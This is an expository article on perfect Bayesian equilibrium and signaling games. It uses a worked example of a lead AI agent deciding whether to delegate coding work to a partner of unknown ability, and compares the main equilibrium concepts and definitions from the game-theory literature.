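# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a model of collaboration between AI agents that do not know each other's types

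## Collaboration as a game with hidden types

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. It applies to games that unfold over time and in which some players know things that others do not. An equilibrium consists of a plan of action for every player and a set of probabilities for whatever each player cannot see, and the plans and probabilities must be consistent with each other. Economists and political scientists use the concept to study price wars, auctions and conflicts between states.

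It also suits much of what AI agents now do. A language-model agent is a language model run with instructions, memory and tools to act over several steps. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on groups of such agents by the usual elements of a game: players, strategies, payoffs and information. In some of these systems, one designer sets up the whole team. MetaGPT, a framework for software engineering, gives its agents roles such as project manager, architect and developer. Collaboration is harder when an agent has to work with one that somebody else built, whose model and instructions it cannot inspect. Its decisions about whether to hand over work and how to interpret the partner's claims then depend on information that only one side has.

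### The parts of a game, in one example

Suppose a lead agent can do a coding task alone or delegate it to a partner it has never worked with. The partner is capable with probability 0.4 and otherwise weak. Delegating gives the lead 5 if the partner is capable and −5 if it is weak, because bad code has to be found and undone. Working alone gives the lead 0. A partner of either type gets 3 if the lead delegates and 0 otherwise.

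Before the lead decides, the partner may attach tests to its offer. Writing them lowers a capable partner's payoff by 1 and a weak partner's by 4, since a weak partner needs many more attempts. The tests affect the lead's payoff only through what they might reveal about the partner's type. Each pair of numbers below gives the lead's payoff and then the partner's.

| Partner | Tests attached? | Lead delegates | Lead works alone |
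|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | No | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Capable | Yes | 5, 2 | 0, −1 |
| Weak | No | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Weak | Yes | −5, −1 | 0, −4 |

The lead and the partner are the *players*. Their *actions* are the choices open to them when they move, and the *payoffs* are numbers that rank the results for each player. When the result is uncertain, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. As Hao and colleagues note, a real language-model agent's possible moves include any text it could write, so a choice between "tests" and "no tests" is a drastic simplification.

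A *history* is the record of actions and messages so far. Game theorists usually draw the possible histories as a tree. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) describes the convention that each point at which play continues belongs to one player, who picks one of the branches leading out of it. Four points in the delegation tree belong to the lead, because the partner may be capable or weak and may or may not have attached tests. The lead sees only whether tests are attached, so it cannot tell a capable partner with tests from a weak partner with tests. Those two points form one *information set*, a group of points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The two points without tests form another.

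Columbia University's lecture slides *Dynamic Games/Extensive-form Games* define a *strategy* as a complete plan with an action for every information set at which the player might move, including those that the plan itself rules out. The lead's strategy therefore specifies one action for an offer with tests and one for an offer without, which makes four possible strategies. The partner also has four, since its strategy specifies one action if it is capable and one if it is weak.

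A partner's strategy includes a plan for being weak even when the partner knows it is capable, because the lead needs that plan to interpret what the partner does. Tests are evidence of ability only if a weak partner would have been less likely to attach them, so the lead's choice depends on the whole strategy, not only on the part the partner carries out.

A *best response* is a choice that maximizes a player's expected payoff, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. A player's "belief" here is a probability in the model, not a claim about what happens inside the software.

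### Turning an unknown partner into a lottery

The example assumed that both agents knew the probability was 0.4. Game theorists had no accepted way to arrive at such a shared probability until the economist John Harsanyi supplied one in three linked papers of 1967 and 1968. Earlier theory dealt almost entirely with games whose rules and payoffs every player knew. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) blamed the slow progress on other games on an infinite regress. The lead's choice depends on what it expects the partner's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the partner expects the lead's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the partner thinks the lead expects, and so on. Larger groups require more expectations at each level. In a group of five, the first two levels alone require each agent to have four expectations about the others' payoffs and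 sixteen about the others' expectations.

Harsanyi avoided this problem by adding a chance move at the start of the game that draws a *type* for each player. A player's type is everything it knows privately that bears on the game, including its costs, its resources, its goals, and how much it has learned about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the *prior*, the probabilities of the possible types before anyone acts. This turns uncertainty about which game they are playing ("incomplete information") into uncertainty about an earlier move in a game whose rules everyone knows ("imperfect information"), which game theory already had tools to analyze.

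Harsanyi also pictured the players as drawn at random from populations of mixed types, so the lottery doesn't have to be taken literally. This reading seems more natural for AI agents. If a lead agent finds its partner in a marketplace where four in ten agents can do the job, the 0.4 probability that its partner is capable comes from the mix of agents in that marketplace.

The regress of beliefs about beliefs still exists, but within the types. Manea's *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, shows that once the types and the prior are fixed, each type has a full hierarchy of beliefs about payoffs, about others' beliefs, and so on. In the delegation game this hierarchy is very simple, because the lead has no private information and so only one type. The partner knows that the lead's initial belief is 0.4, the lead knows that the partner knows this, and the higher levels add no uncertainty.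 If the lead might have seen the partner's past work, and the partner didn't know whether it had, the lead would need two types as well.

The model depends on all players sharing the same prior, which is a strong assumption because some sets of beliefs cannot come from any single lottery. Suppose the lead is either optimistic, believing its partner is capable with probability 0.8, or pessimistic, believing so with probability 0.2. If both beliefs come from one lottery, optimistic leads must meet capable partners more often than pessimistic leads do, so a capable partner should assign a higher probability to an optimistic lead than a weak partner does. If capable and weak partners both put that probability at one half, no common prior fits. Harsanyi set such cases aside for most of his analysis, though he credited the game theorist Reinhard Selten with a version that treats every type as a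 separate player and can handle them.

He defended the common prior by arguing that people who seem to start from different probabilities must really have different information, so the model should start before they acquired it. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, lists three doubts about this argument. First, nobody can prove it. Second, even if it is true at some level, nobody could write down or analyse the model it requires, which for people might have to start before their DNA was determined. Third, it relies on the principle of insufficient reason, the disputed rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them.

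Software agents seem at first to be better placed than people on this score, because a designer could estimate a defensible prior for the lead from test results or records of past jobs. But this does not make the prior common, since the partner may have seen other records, or none, and may not know which ones the lead relies on.

### Ability, aims and ways of behaving

"Type" covers several kinds of ignorance about a partner, and they call for different treatment.

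One is ignorance of *ability*: whether the partner can write working code, which tools it has, and how much a given effort reduces its payoff. Only ability is hidden in the delegation game. Harsanyi pointed out that such ignorance can be described in more than one way. An army that does not know how many guns the enemy has may be unsure what an attack would do, or unsure which attacks are possible. The same is true of a partner that may be unable to run the code it writes. The choice of description makes no mathematical difference, because one can treat an impossible action as a possible one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it.

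An agent may also be uncertain about its partner's *aims*. A partner may be able to finish the task but have instructions to spend as little computing time as possible, or to favour its own operator's products. In the model, the payoffs then differ between types. A lead that treats uncertainty about aims as uncertainty about ability will look for the wrong evidence, because it will learn little from a demanding test of skill about what the partner is trying to achieve.

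A partner also has a *way of behaving*, the rule that determines what it does from what it has seen. An equilibrium model does not normally treat this as a separate unknown. The modeller specifies abilities and aims and works out behaviour from them, assuming that every player chooses well. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) instead treats a type as a complete way of behaving, an approach common in AI research on unfamiliar partners. Each type is a "blackbox" program that takes in the history and returns a probability for each action. The agent starts with a list of such programs, compares their predictions with what its partner does, and bases its plans on those that fit best.

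Albrecht and colleagues prefer this to an equilibrium for two reasons. An equilibrium assumes that every player is perfectly rational, which is hard to justify for an unknown partner. It also prescribes behaviour for every player, while a designer usually controls only one. They drop the common prior too, and mention in a footnote that, according to Selten, the early controversy over Harsanyi's games was precisely about the assumption that players know the true distribution of types.

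These objections are fair, but the black-box approach treats a partner as a fixed program, which does not explain why the partner behaves as it does. It therefore gives no basis for predicting how the partner would change if the lead adopted a new policy. For example, if the lead begins to reward tests, weak partners may begin to write them. An analysis that derives behaviour from payoffs can be used to predict whether they would. A list of programs can capture this shift only if it includes a program that responds to the reward in this way.

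### Shared and partly shared payoffs

Collaborating agents may want different things, but in a *common-payoff game* they want the same thing, because every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2011) illustrates this with two firefighting agents at a burning house. One agent can imperfectly observe the neighbouring house on the left, and the other can imperfectly observe the one on the right. An agent that sees flames next door would like to go there, but whether it should depends on whether its teammate will stay, which depends on what the teammate has seen. Each agent's type is its observation. Neither agent has a motive to mislead the other, and the only difficulty is that each must act well with just part of the information.

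Even so, Oliehoek and colleagues assume that somebody solves the game centrally in advance and gives each agent its part of the solution. That is reasonable for a team with one designer, but agents that are strangers to each other have had no chance to plan this way.

In other games, the agents' interests only partly overlap. Hao and colleagues write an agent's payoff in these games as a weighted sum, α × (own payoff) + (1 − α) × (team payoff), where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0 for every agent, this is a common-payoff game, and as α rises, an agent's own payoff counts for more.

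In the delegation game, the agents' interests are partly shared. Both gain from delegation when the partner is capable, but when the partner is weak, it still earns 3 while the lead loses 5. A weak partner would therefore like to pass for a capable one, and the lead has reason to discount an unsupported claim of competence. If the partner received the lead's payoff instead, a weak partner would be glad to admit its weakness, and the problem would mostly disappear.

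### Beliefs and the lead's threshold

Write *b* for the lead's belief that the partner is capable. Delegating then has an expected payoff of

5*b* − 5(1 − *b*) = 10*b* − 5,

and working alone gives 0. The lead therefore delegates only if *b* is at least 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 it is indifferent. On the prior alone *b* is 0.4, delegation is worth −1, and the lead does the task itself.

The lead and capable partners both lose from this. A lead that could see its partner's type would delegate four times in ten and earn 5 each time, for an average of 2. Each capable partner misses out on a job worth 3.

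In general, the threshold equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain. Magazinnik's *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, another set of MIT slides, gives an example in which one country considers starting a conflict with another. The first gains 4 if the second backs down and loses 8 if the second escalates, so it needs a probability of at least two thirds that the second is the type that backs down. For the same reason, agents that can do serious damage if they turn out to be weak should face a higher threshold.

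To get past 0.5 the lead has to learn something, and *Bayes' rule* says how far a piece of evidence should move it. The new probability of a type is its old probability, multiplied by the chance that this type would produce the evidence, and divided by the overall chance of the evidence:

Pr(type | evidence) = Pr(type) × Pr(evidence | type) / Pr(evidence).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that capable partners attach tests 90% of the time and weak partners 30% of the time. When the lead sees tests, its belief becomes

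(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67,

which is enough to delegate. When it sees none, the same rule gives 0.04 / 0.46, or about 0.09. Silence is evidence too.

Applying the rule is arithmetic, but the 90% and the 30% it uses are the partner's strategy, which the partner chooses based on how it expects the lead to react. If tests reliably won the job, weak partners would probably attach them more than 30% of the time. The lead's belief and the partner's behaviour therefore have to be determined together.

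### Where Nash equilibrium falls short

The standard tool for analysing choices that depend on one another is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomise.

*Bayesian Nash equilibrium* extends this to games with types. As Manea defines it, a strategy assigns an action to each type a player may have, and every one of those actions must be a best response for that type. In symbols, for each player *i*, each type *t*ᵢ and each alternative action *a*ᵢ,

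E[*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ)) | *t*ᵢ] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ)) | *t*ᵢ].

Here *u* is the payoff, *s* the strategy, and the subscript −*i* stands for everyone other than player *i*. The E is an average over the others' types, using the probabilities that player *i* holds once it knows its own type. (Payoffs may depend on the types as well, which the notation leaves out.)

This works well when all players act once and at the same moment, because the formula uses the probabilities they held before play began, and nothing happens during the game to change them. When one player moves first and another watches, the first move can change the second player's beliefs. Magazinnik gives a version of the conflict example in which only the first country knows how much escalation would harm its opponent. Suppose it attacks only when the harm would be too great for the opponent to escalate. The opponent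 then takes any attack as a sign of great harm, and backs down. But if the opponent always backs down, the first country would do better to attack when the harm would be small as well, and an attack would no longer be a sign of great harm. Beliefs in such a game depend on how it is played, so a solution must include the players' beliefs at each point.

The Nash condition can still be applied to a game played over time if we treat each player's full plan as a single choice made at the start. It rules out bad instructions for positions that play reaches, because the player could raise its expected payoff by changing them. But an instruction for a position that play never reaches doesn't affect the player's expected payoff, so the condition allows even a foolish one, which can work as a threat.

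In Magazinnik's example, one player can send a small fleet, a big fleet, or no ships against an island. The island's owner sees whether ships are coming but not how many. Whichever fleet arrives, the owner is worse off fighting than giving way. Yet "send no ships" together with "fight if any come" is a Nash equilibrium, because the threat keeps the attacker at home and the owner never has to carry it out. A sensible attacker would send ships anyway, expecting the owner to give way. A reviewing agent relies on the same kind of threat if it plans to redo every submission from scratch, even though doing so would leave it worse off than accepting the work.

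*Subgame perfection*, an older remedy for empty threats, does not rule out the bluff here. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game by itself. Because the owner cannot tell which fleet it faces, no such part begins at the owner's decision.

The delegation game has the same structure. The lead never knows which type of partner it faces when it decides, so no part of the game can be solved separately. If neither type ever attaches tests, Bayesian Nash equilibrium puts almost no constraint on how the lead plans to respond to an offer with tests. Bayes' rule can't determine what the lead should believe after such an offer, because the offer has probability zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. The lead's planned response still matters, because it determines whether a capable partner would gain by attaching tests.

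## What perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires of strategies and beliefs

If the lead plans to turn away a partner that attaches tests, perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the lead to hold a belief about that partner that makes turning it away the best choice. The equilibrium must specify this belief along with the plan, even if the strategies imply that no partner will ever attach tests.

### Assessments

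Game theorists write a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as an *assessment*, a pair (σ, μ) that Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced in *Sequential Equilibria*. σ gives each player a complete strategy, which may include random choices. μ gives a probability to every point in every information set, with the probabilities in each set adding up to 1. As Bonanno (2010) explains in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, μ represents what players believe about past moves, and σ what they expect from then on.

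An assessment of the delegation game has six entries. Four are actions: what a capable partner does, what a weak partner does, what the lead does when it sees tests, and what the lead does when it sees none. The other two are the probabilities the lead assigns to its partner being capable after seeing tests, *b*(tests), and after seeing none, *b*(none). The assessment includes no beliefs for the partner because the partner moves first and knows its own type.

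*Sequential rationality* requires each player's strategy to be a best response from every information set onward. Let *I* be an information set at which player *i* moves and *h* a point in it. Write *U*ᵢ(σ | *h*) for the player's expected payoff if play starts at *h* and everyone follows σ. The player doesn't know which point it is at, so it averages over them using its beliefs:

*U*ᵢ(σ, μ | *I*) = Σ μ(*h*) × *U*ᵢ(σ | *h*), summed over the points *h* in *I*.

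Sequential rationality then says that, for every player *i*, every information set *I* of that player and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

*U*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, μ | *I*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, μ | *I*).

In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) call this average the player's "believed utility" and add that only alternatives without random choices need to be checked.

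Unlike Nash equilibrium, perfect Bayesian equilibrium also imposes this condition at information sets that play would never reach. Fighting is not a best response for the island's owner under any belief about the fleet, so the condition rules out the owner's threat to fight. It likewise rules out the reviewing agent's threat to redo every submission.

*Belief consistency* requires beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If the strategies reach *I* with positive probability, then

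μ(*h*) = Pr(*h* | σ) / Pr(*I* | σ).

Suppose capable partners attach tests with probability *c* and weak partners with probability *w*. Then

*b*(tests) = 0.4*c* / (0.4*c* + 0.6*w*),

and *b*(none) has the same form, with 1 − *c* and 1 − *w* in place of *c* and *w*.

According to Ray (2006), in *Sequential Games with Incomplete Information*, the strategies must be rational given the beliefs, and the beliefs must be rational given the strategies. Because each depends on the other, such games are harder to solve than games in which everyone sees every move. Those games can be solved by finding the best last move, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. In the delegation game, this method fails at the first step because the lead's best last move depends on its beliefs about the partner.

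One way to find an equilibrium is to guess the strategies, compute the beliefs they imply, and check whether any agent would want to change its strategy. If capable partners attach tests 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, as in the earlier example, the lead would delegate only when it sees tests. A weak partner would then lose 4 by attaching tests and gain 3 from the job, so it would do better to stop attaching them. A capable partner loses only 1 by attaching tests, so it would want to attach them every time. The guess is therefore not an equilibrium, but these changes lead to one.

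### The two equilibria of the delegation game

If capable partners always attach tests and weak partners never do, the lead's belief that its partner is capable is 1 when it sees tests and 0 when it doesn't. The lead still delegates only when it sees tests, so neither type of partner wants to change its strategy again. This equilibrium is *separating* because the two types act differently, which reveals the partner's type to the lead.

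The game also has a *pooling* equilibrium, in which both types act alike. Neither type attaches tests, and the lead works alone whatever it sees. The lead learns nothing from an offer without tests, so *b*(none) stays at the prior of 0.4. The other belief, *b*(tests), can be any number *q* from 0 to 0.5.

The table gives the payoff of whoever is deciding, first from the planned action and then, in brackets, from the alternative.

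| Decision | Separating equilibrium | Pooling equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Capable partner | Attaches tests: 2 (no tests: 0) | No tests: 0 (attaches tests: −1) |
| Weak partner | No tests: 0 (attaches tests: −1) | No tests: 0 (attaches tests: −4) |
| Lead, seeing tests | Delegates: 5 (works alone: 0) | Works alone: 0 (delegates: 10*q* − 5, which is 0 or less) |
| Lead, seeing no tests | Works alone: 0 (delegates: −5) | Works alone: 0 (delegates: −1) |

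No bracketed number exceeds the one before it, so nobody gains by deviating from either equilibrium.

In the separating equilibrium, the lead's expected payoff is 2, the same as if it saw its partner's type directly. Proving their type leaves capable partners with 2, instead of the 3 they would get from a lead that recognised them without tests. In the pooling equilibrium, everyone earns 0.

No other outcome is possible. A weak partner gets at most −1 with tests and at least 0 without them, so it never attaches any. If capable partners sometimes attach tests, tests prove ability, and the lead delegates when it sees them. After an offer without tests, the lead's belief that the partner is capable is 0.4 or lower, so the lead works alone. A capable partner therefore gets 2 with tests and 0 without, and always attaches them. This argument depends on a weak partner losing more by attaching tests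 than it gains from the job, and the analysis would change if imitation were easier.

In the pooling equilibrium, tests are *off the equilibrium path*, meaning that they would never appear if everyone followed the equilibrium strategies. Bayes' rule therefore permits any value of the belief *q*, but the equilibrium holds only for some values. If *q* were 0.6, delegating to a partner with tests would be worth 1 to the lead, and capable partners would start attaching tests.

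A belief of 0.5 or less may be reasonable. If the lead thinks unexpected tests are an accident, equally likely with either type, then *q* equals the prior, 0.4. Play doesn't correct the belief either. Capable partners don't attach tests because the lead would ignore them, so the lead never sees any to learn from.

### The intuitive criterion

The delegation game is a *signaling game*, in which an informed sender acts and an uninformed receiver responds. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) observes that such games typically have many equilibria, because the receiver may hold many different beliefs about an unexpected message. The paper proposes several restrictions on these beliefs. The best known is the *intuitive criterion*, which *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) sets out in two steps.

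Take a message *m* that nobody sends in the equilibrium, and let *u*\*(*t*) be the payoff that type *t* gets there. In step one, keep only the types that could hope to do at least as well by sending *m*, which means those for which

max *u*(*t*, *m*, *a*) ≥ *u*\*(*t*).

The maximum covers every action *a* that would be a best response to *m* under some belief of the receiver. Step two assumes that the receiver believes *m* came from one of the remaining types. The equilibrium fails if one of those types would then get more than *u*\*(*t*) even from the least favourable best response.

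In the pooling equilibrium of the delegation game, *m* is an offer with tests, and both types get 0. A weak partner could get at most −1 by attaching tests, so step one removes the weak type. A capable partner could get 2, so the capable type remains. In step two, the lead believes that a partner who attaches tests is capable, and its only best response is to delegate. The capable partner would then get 2 instead of 0 by attaching tests, so the equilibrium fails. The separating equilibrium passes because both kinds of offer occur in it, so Bayes' rule determines both beliefs.

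*Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents the reasoning as an implicit speech that comes with the message. A capable partner might say, "I have attached tests. A weak partner would lose by attaching them even if you hired it, so you should conclude that I am capable."

This case is easy because tests are a bad choice for a weak partner whatever the lead does. The criterion also removes types that would be willing to send the message in a different equilibrium. *14.126 Game Theory* (Manea, 2010) describes Cho and Kreps's example, in which a bully watches a stranger choose beer or quiche for breakfast and then decides whether to pick a fight. The stranger is surly with probability 0.9 and otherwise wimpy. A surly stranger gets 1 from beer, a wimpy one gets 1 from quiche, and a fight lowers either type's payoff by 2. The bully wants to fight only the wimpy type.

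In one equilibrium both types eat quiche, because the bully would fight anyone who drank beer. The wimpy type already gets 1 and could get at most 0 from beer, while the surly type gets 0 and could get 1 from beer. The criterion therefore attributes beer to the surly type, so the bully does not fight a beer drinker, and the equilibrium fails. But in another equilibrium both types drink beer, and the wimpy type does so to avoid a fight. Beer is implausible for the wimpy type only if we assume that it could otherwise eat quiche without a fight.

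The criterion is also less decisive when there are more than two types. Economists then often use a stricter test called D1, which Banks and Sobel proposed in 1987. Under D1, the receiver assigns zero probability to a type if some other type would strictly prefer to send the message under every response that would make the first type willing to send it.

### The objection that beliefs cannot change one at a time

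The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised the main objection to these tests, and Cho and Kreps discussed it in their paper. The criterion changes what the receiver believes about an unexpected message but not what it believes about expected ones. Stiglitz argued that these beliefs have to change together.

Zeng shows the problem in a version of Michael Spence's job-market model. A worker's productivity is either 1 or 2, and the worker knows which. Education doesn't make the worker more productive, but *m* units of it cost a low-productivity worker *m* and a high-productivity worker *m*/2. Firms see only the worker's education and pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect.

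Suppose one worker in ten has low productivity. If nobody gets any education, firms pay everyone the average of 1.9. If a low-productivity worker unexpectedly got 0.15 units of education, they would get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is less than 1.9. A high-productivity worker could get 2 − 0.075 = 1.925, which is more. By the intuitive criterion, firms should conclude that a worker with 0.15 units has high productivity and pay them 2, so the equilibrium without education fails.

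But if firms expect high workers to get this education, they should conclude that workers without it are low and pay them 1. Low workers would then want the education too, since 1.85 is more than 1. Once everyone has it, firms learn nothing from it and the wage returns to 1.9. A high worker would end up with 1.825, less than before, and so has no reason to deviate.

The Intuitive Criterion selects the separating outcome no matter how rare low workers are. In that outcome, high workers buy a full unit of education and get a payoff of 1.5, while low workers get 1. When only one worker in ten is low, both types would be better off if neither bought education. Cho and Kreps admitted that "the Intuitive Criterion is not completely intuitive".

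This objection does not save the pooling equilibrium of the delegation game. Suppose capable partners begin to attach tests, and the lead then treats a partner without tests as weak. A weak partner gets 0 if it does nothing and −1 if it copies the capable partners, so it does nothing. The new beliefs are consistent, and they are the beliefs of the separating equilibrium. Stiglitz's argument works only if some type would imitate the deviation once its old position got worse, and no type in the delegation game would.

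Zeng compares whole equilibria instead of adjusting single beliefs. In the two-type job market, this method selects the outcome that high-type workers prefer, which is education when more than half the workers are low-type and no education otherwise.

Wolitzky's version of the objection is that if players can make speeches about their deviations, the model should include those speeches as moves. Wolitzky also lists approaches that avoid the difficulty by giving every message some chance of occurring, or by lowering the receiver's payoff when it looks at the message. These approaches do not always agree with the intuitive criterion, as the delegation game shows. Suppose the lead sometimes thinks it sees tests when there are none, equally often with either type. If no partner attaches tests, apparent tests leave its belief at 0.4, so it works alone and the pooling equilibrium survives. Suppose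 instead that reading an offer slightly lowers the lead's payoff. If the lead expects never to find tests, it has no reason to look, and a capable partner has no reason to write tests that the lead won't read. The pooling equilibrium survives again, without any odd belief to support it.

The argument against the pooling equilibrium therefore depends on the lead noticing the tests and considering why an agent would make the effort to attach them.

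### Four definitions

Game theorists agree that perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires sequential rationality and Bayes' rule along the equilibrium path, but they disagree about what it requires of beliefs off the path. Manea concludes that the literature has no single clear definition because different authors impose different conditions. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Watson (2025) complains that applied papers often claim to use Bayes' rule "where applicable" without explaining when the rule applies.

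**Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium** requires only that some belief justify each action off the equilibrium path. That suffices for the two equilibria above, but in other games it allows strange inferences. Watson gives an example in which a sender chooses a test of something it has not seen, say a piece of software that is good or bad with equal probability. The receiver sees which test the sender chose and the result. Accepting gives the receiver 1 if the software is good and −2 if it is bad, and rejecting gives 0. The sender always wants acceptance.

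The sender's best choice is a lenient test that passes all good software and half of the bad. Software that passes is then good with probability 2/3, which is just enough for the receiver to accept it, so the receiver accepts three times in four. But weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium also allows an outcome in which the sender chooses a perfectly accurate test and the receiver accepts only half the time. The sender avoids the lenient test because the receiver plans to treat a pass on it as proof that the software is bad. The definition allows this inference even though the sender knew nothing about the software and so couldn't have revealed anything by its choice of test.

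**Fudenberg and Tirole's definition**, from *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (1991), excludes inferences of this kind, but only in finite games played in stages, where everyone sees all earlier actions and the players' types are independent. Watson's example falls outside this class. Under the definition, beliefs about one player's type may change only in response to that player's own actions, and beliefs about different players must remain independent.

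Players must also keep using Bayes' rule after a surprise. Suppose that unexpected tests leave the lead with a belief of 0.5 that its partner is capable, and the partner then sends a message that, under the strategies, capable partners send 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. The lead's new belief has to be 0.8, whereas the weak definition would allow any value from 0 to 1.

**Bonanno's definition** covers every finite game. It uses a theory of belief revision named AGM after its originators, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. One must be able to rank all the possible histories by plausibility under these rules:

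- An action that the strategies use with positive probability leaves a history exactly as plausible as it was.
- An action that the strategies never use makes it less plausible.
- At each information set, the player gives positive probability to the most plausible histories and to no others.

Bayes' rule then has to hold among histories of the same rank, including those off the path.

Bonanno illustrates this with a three-player game that can be read as a story about a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The planner can do a job alone, send work straight to the reviewer, or pass it to the coder, who works carefully or hastily before it goes to the reviewer. The reviewer can't tell which route the work took, and rejecting it is right only if the coder was hasty.

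Suppose the planner's strategy is to do the job alone, the coder's is to be careful, and the reviewer's is to reject any work it receives. With Bonanno's payoffs, the planner earns 1 by working alone, but would earn 2 by sending work straight to the reviewer if the reviewer accepted it. The reviewer can justify rejection only by believing that the planner involved the coder and that the coder was then hasty, both contrary to their strategies. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief, but Bonanno's ranking rules it out, because the coder getting the work and being careful requires one departure from the strategies, and the coder being hasty requires a further one. Ray, who discusses a similar game, compares the preference for the smallest set of deviations to Occam's razor.

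**Sequential equilibrium**, the concept of Kreps and Wilson, is the most demanding of the four. It treats surprises as the result of small mistakes, or "trembles". An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent in their sense if there is a sequence of strategies σ¹, σ², … such that

- every σᵐ gives every action a positive probability,
- σᵐ approaches σ, and
- the beliefs μᵐ that Bayes' rule yields from σᵐ approach μ.

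Every action has positive probability in each σᵐ, so Bayes' rule defines beliefs at every information set, and players adopt the limit of those beliefs as m grows.

Trembles do not remove the pooling equilibrium of the delegation game. If both types attach tests by mistake with the same small probability ε, *q* is 0.4. If capable partners make the mistake with probability ε² and weak ones with probability ε, *q* falls towards 0 as ε shrinks. Other error rates can produce any value of *q* between 0 and 1.

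Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium differ on whether one player's mistake can change beliefs about another player. Suppose the lead has two partners, A and B, with independent abilities, and neither knows the other's. A attaches tests that nobody expected, and the lead concludes that B must be weak. Because A doesn't know B's ability, A makes this mistake at the same rate whether B is capable or weak, so the mistake is no evidence of B's ability. Bonanno's ranking still permits the inference, because its rules don't compare two histories that both contain the same unexpected action. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions forbid it. Their definition is stricter than Bonanno's in this respect, although it covers fewer games.

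| Belief | Weak version | Fudenberg and Tirole | Bonanno | Kreps and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected tests probably come from a weak partner | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The coder got the work unexpectedly and was also hasty | Allowed | Game not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A's unexpected tests show that B is weak | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

Sequential equilibrium also requires different players to agree in their beliefs about unexpected moves. In one of Ray's examples, the first player can stop the game or choose between two moves, *a* and *b*. The second player can't tell *a* from *b*, and may pass the game on to a third, who can't tell them apart either. Under the strategies in this example, the first player stops and the second would never pass the game on. In a sequential equilibrium, the second player can't be certain that the first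 chose *a* if the third would be certain that the first chose *b*.

Manea reports the natural criticism that different players have no clear reason to share a theory about something that was never meant to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes that players agree about each other's strategies, and assuming that they also agree about mistakes is similar. This reply is weaker for agents from different developers, which have had no chance to settle on a common explanation for odd behaviour.

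The definition has technical drawbacks too. Finding a suitable sequence of trembles can be laborious, and the concept is not defined for games with infinitely many actions, such as those where a player can choose any price. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that players cannot always explain consistent beliefs by a single conjecture about their opponents' strategies, although Kreps and Wilson had thought they could.

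Watson proposes a more modest remedy, "plain consistency". If a player regards two aspects of the others' strategies as independent, and a surprise concerns only one of them, the player must still use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the other. In the software example, the receiver must therefore give a pass on the lenient test its usual weight as evidence. Plain consistency also works in infinite games.

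All four definitions give the same two outcomes in the delegation game, so the choice among them doesn't matter there. Zeng notes that in signaling games of this kind every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium. The definitions can give different outcomes in longer games and in games with more players, such as those played by most teams of agents. Manea recommends sequential equilibrium because its definition is clear. Konicki and colleagues chose Bonanno's version for their algorithm because a program can check it more easily.

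### Existence

A finite game has at least one perfect Bayesian equilibrium under any of these definitions if its players have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they once knew or did. Kreps and Wilson proved that every such game has a sequential equilibrium, which also meets the conditions of the other definitions wherever they apply. The equilibrium may require players to randomise. A language-model agent that loses early messages when its context fills up does not have perfect recall.

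The theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Manea reports that Kreps and Wilson showed that the number of equilibrium outcomes is finite for almost all payoffs, though infinitely many beliefs may support the same outcome. The delegation game has two equilibrium outcomes, and the one without tests holds for every value of *q* from 0 to 0.5.

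## How claims, evidence and repeated dealings reveal a partner's type

The separating equilibrium of the delegation game depends on how much effort tests take each type of partner. The job is worth 3 to both types, and effort is measured in the same units. A capable partner attaches tests only if they take it at most 3 units of effort, and a weak partner leaves them off only if they would take it at least 3. The example meets both conditions, with efforts of 1 and 4. If the job were worth 5, a weak partner could attach tests and still gain 1, so more valuable jobs need harder tests to separate the types.

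### Signals that cost the weak more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, made this difference in cost the critical assumption. If a signal costs every applicant the same, they all invest in it equally and employers learn nothing. Spence also distinguished signals, which applicants can change, from "indices" such as age, which they can't. For an AI agent, attached tests are a signal, while the release date of its underlying model is an index. A signal that is informative for one job can be useless for another. For example, clear documentation may show that a partner can write a manual without showing that it can find security flaws.

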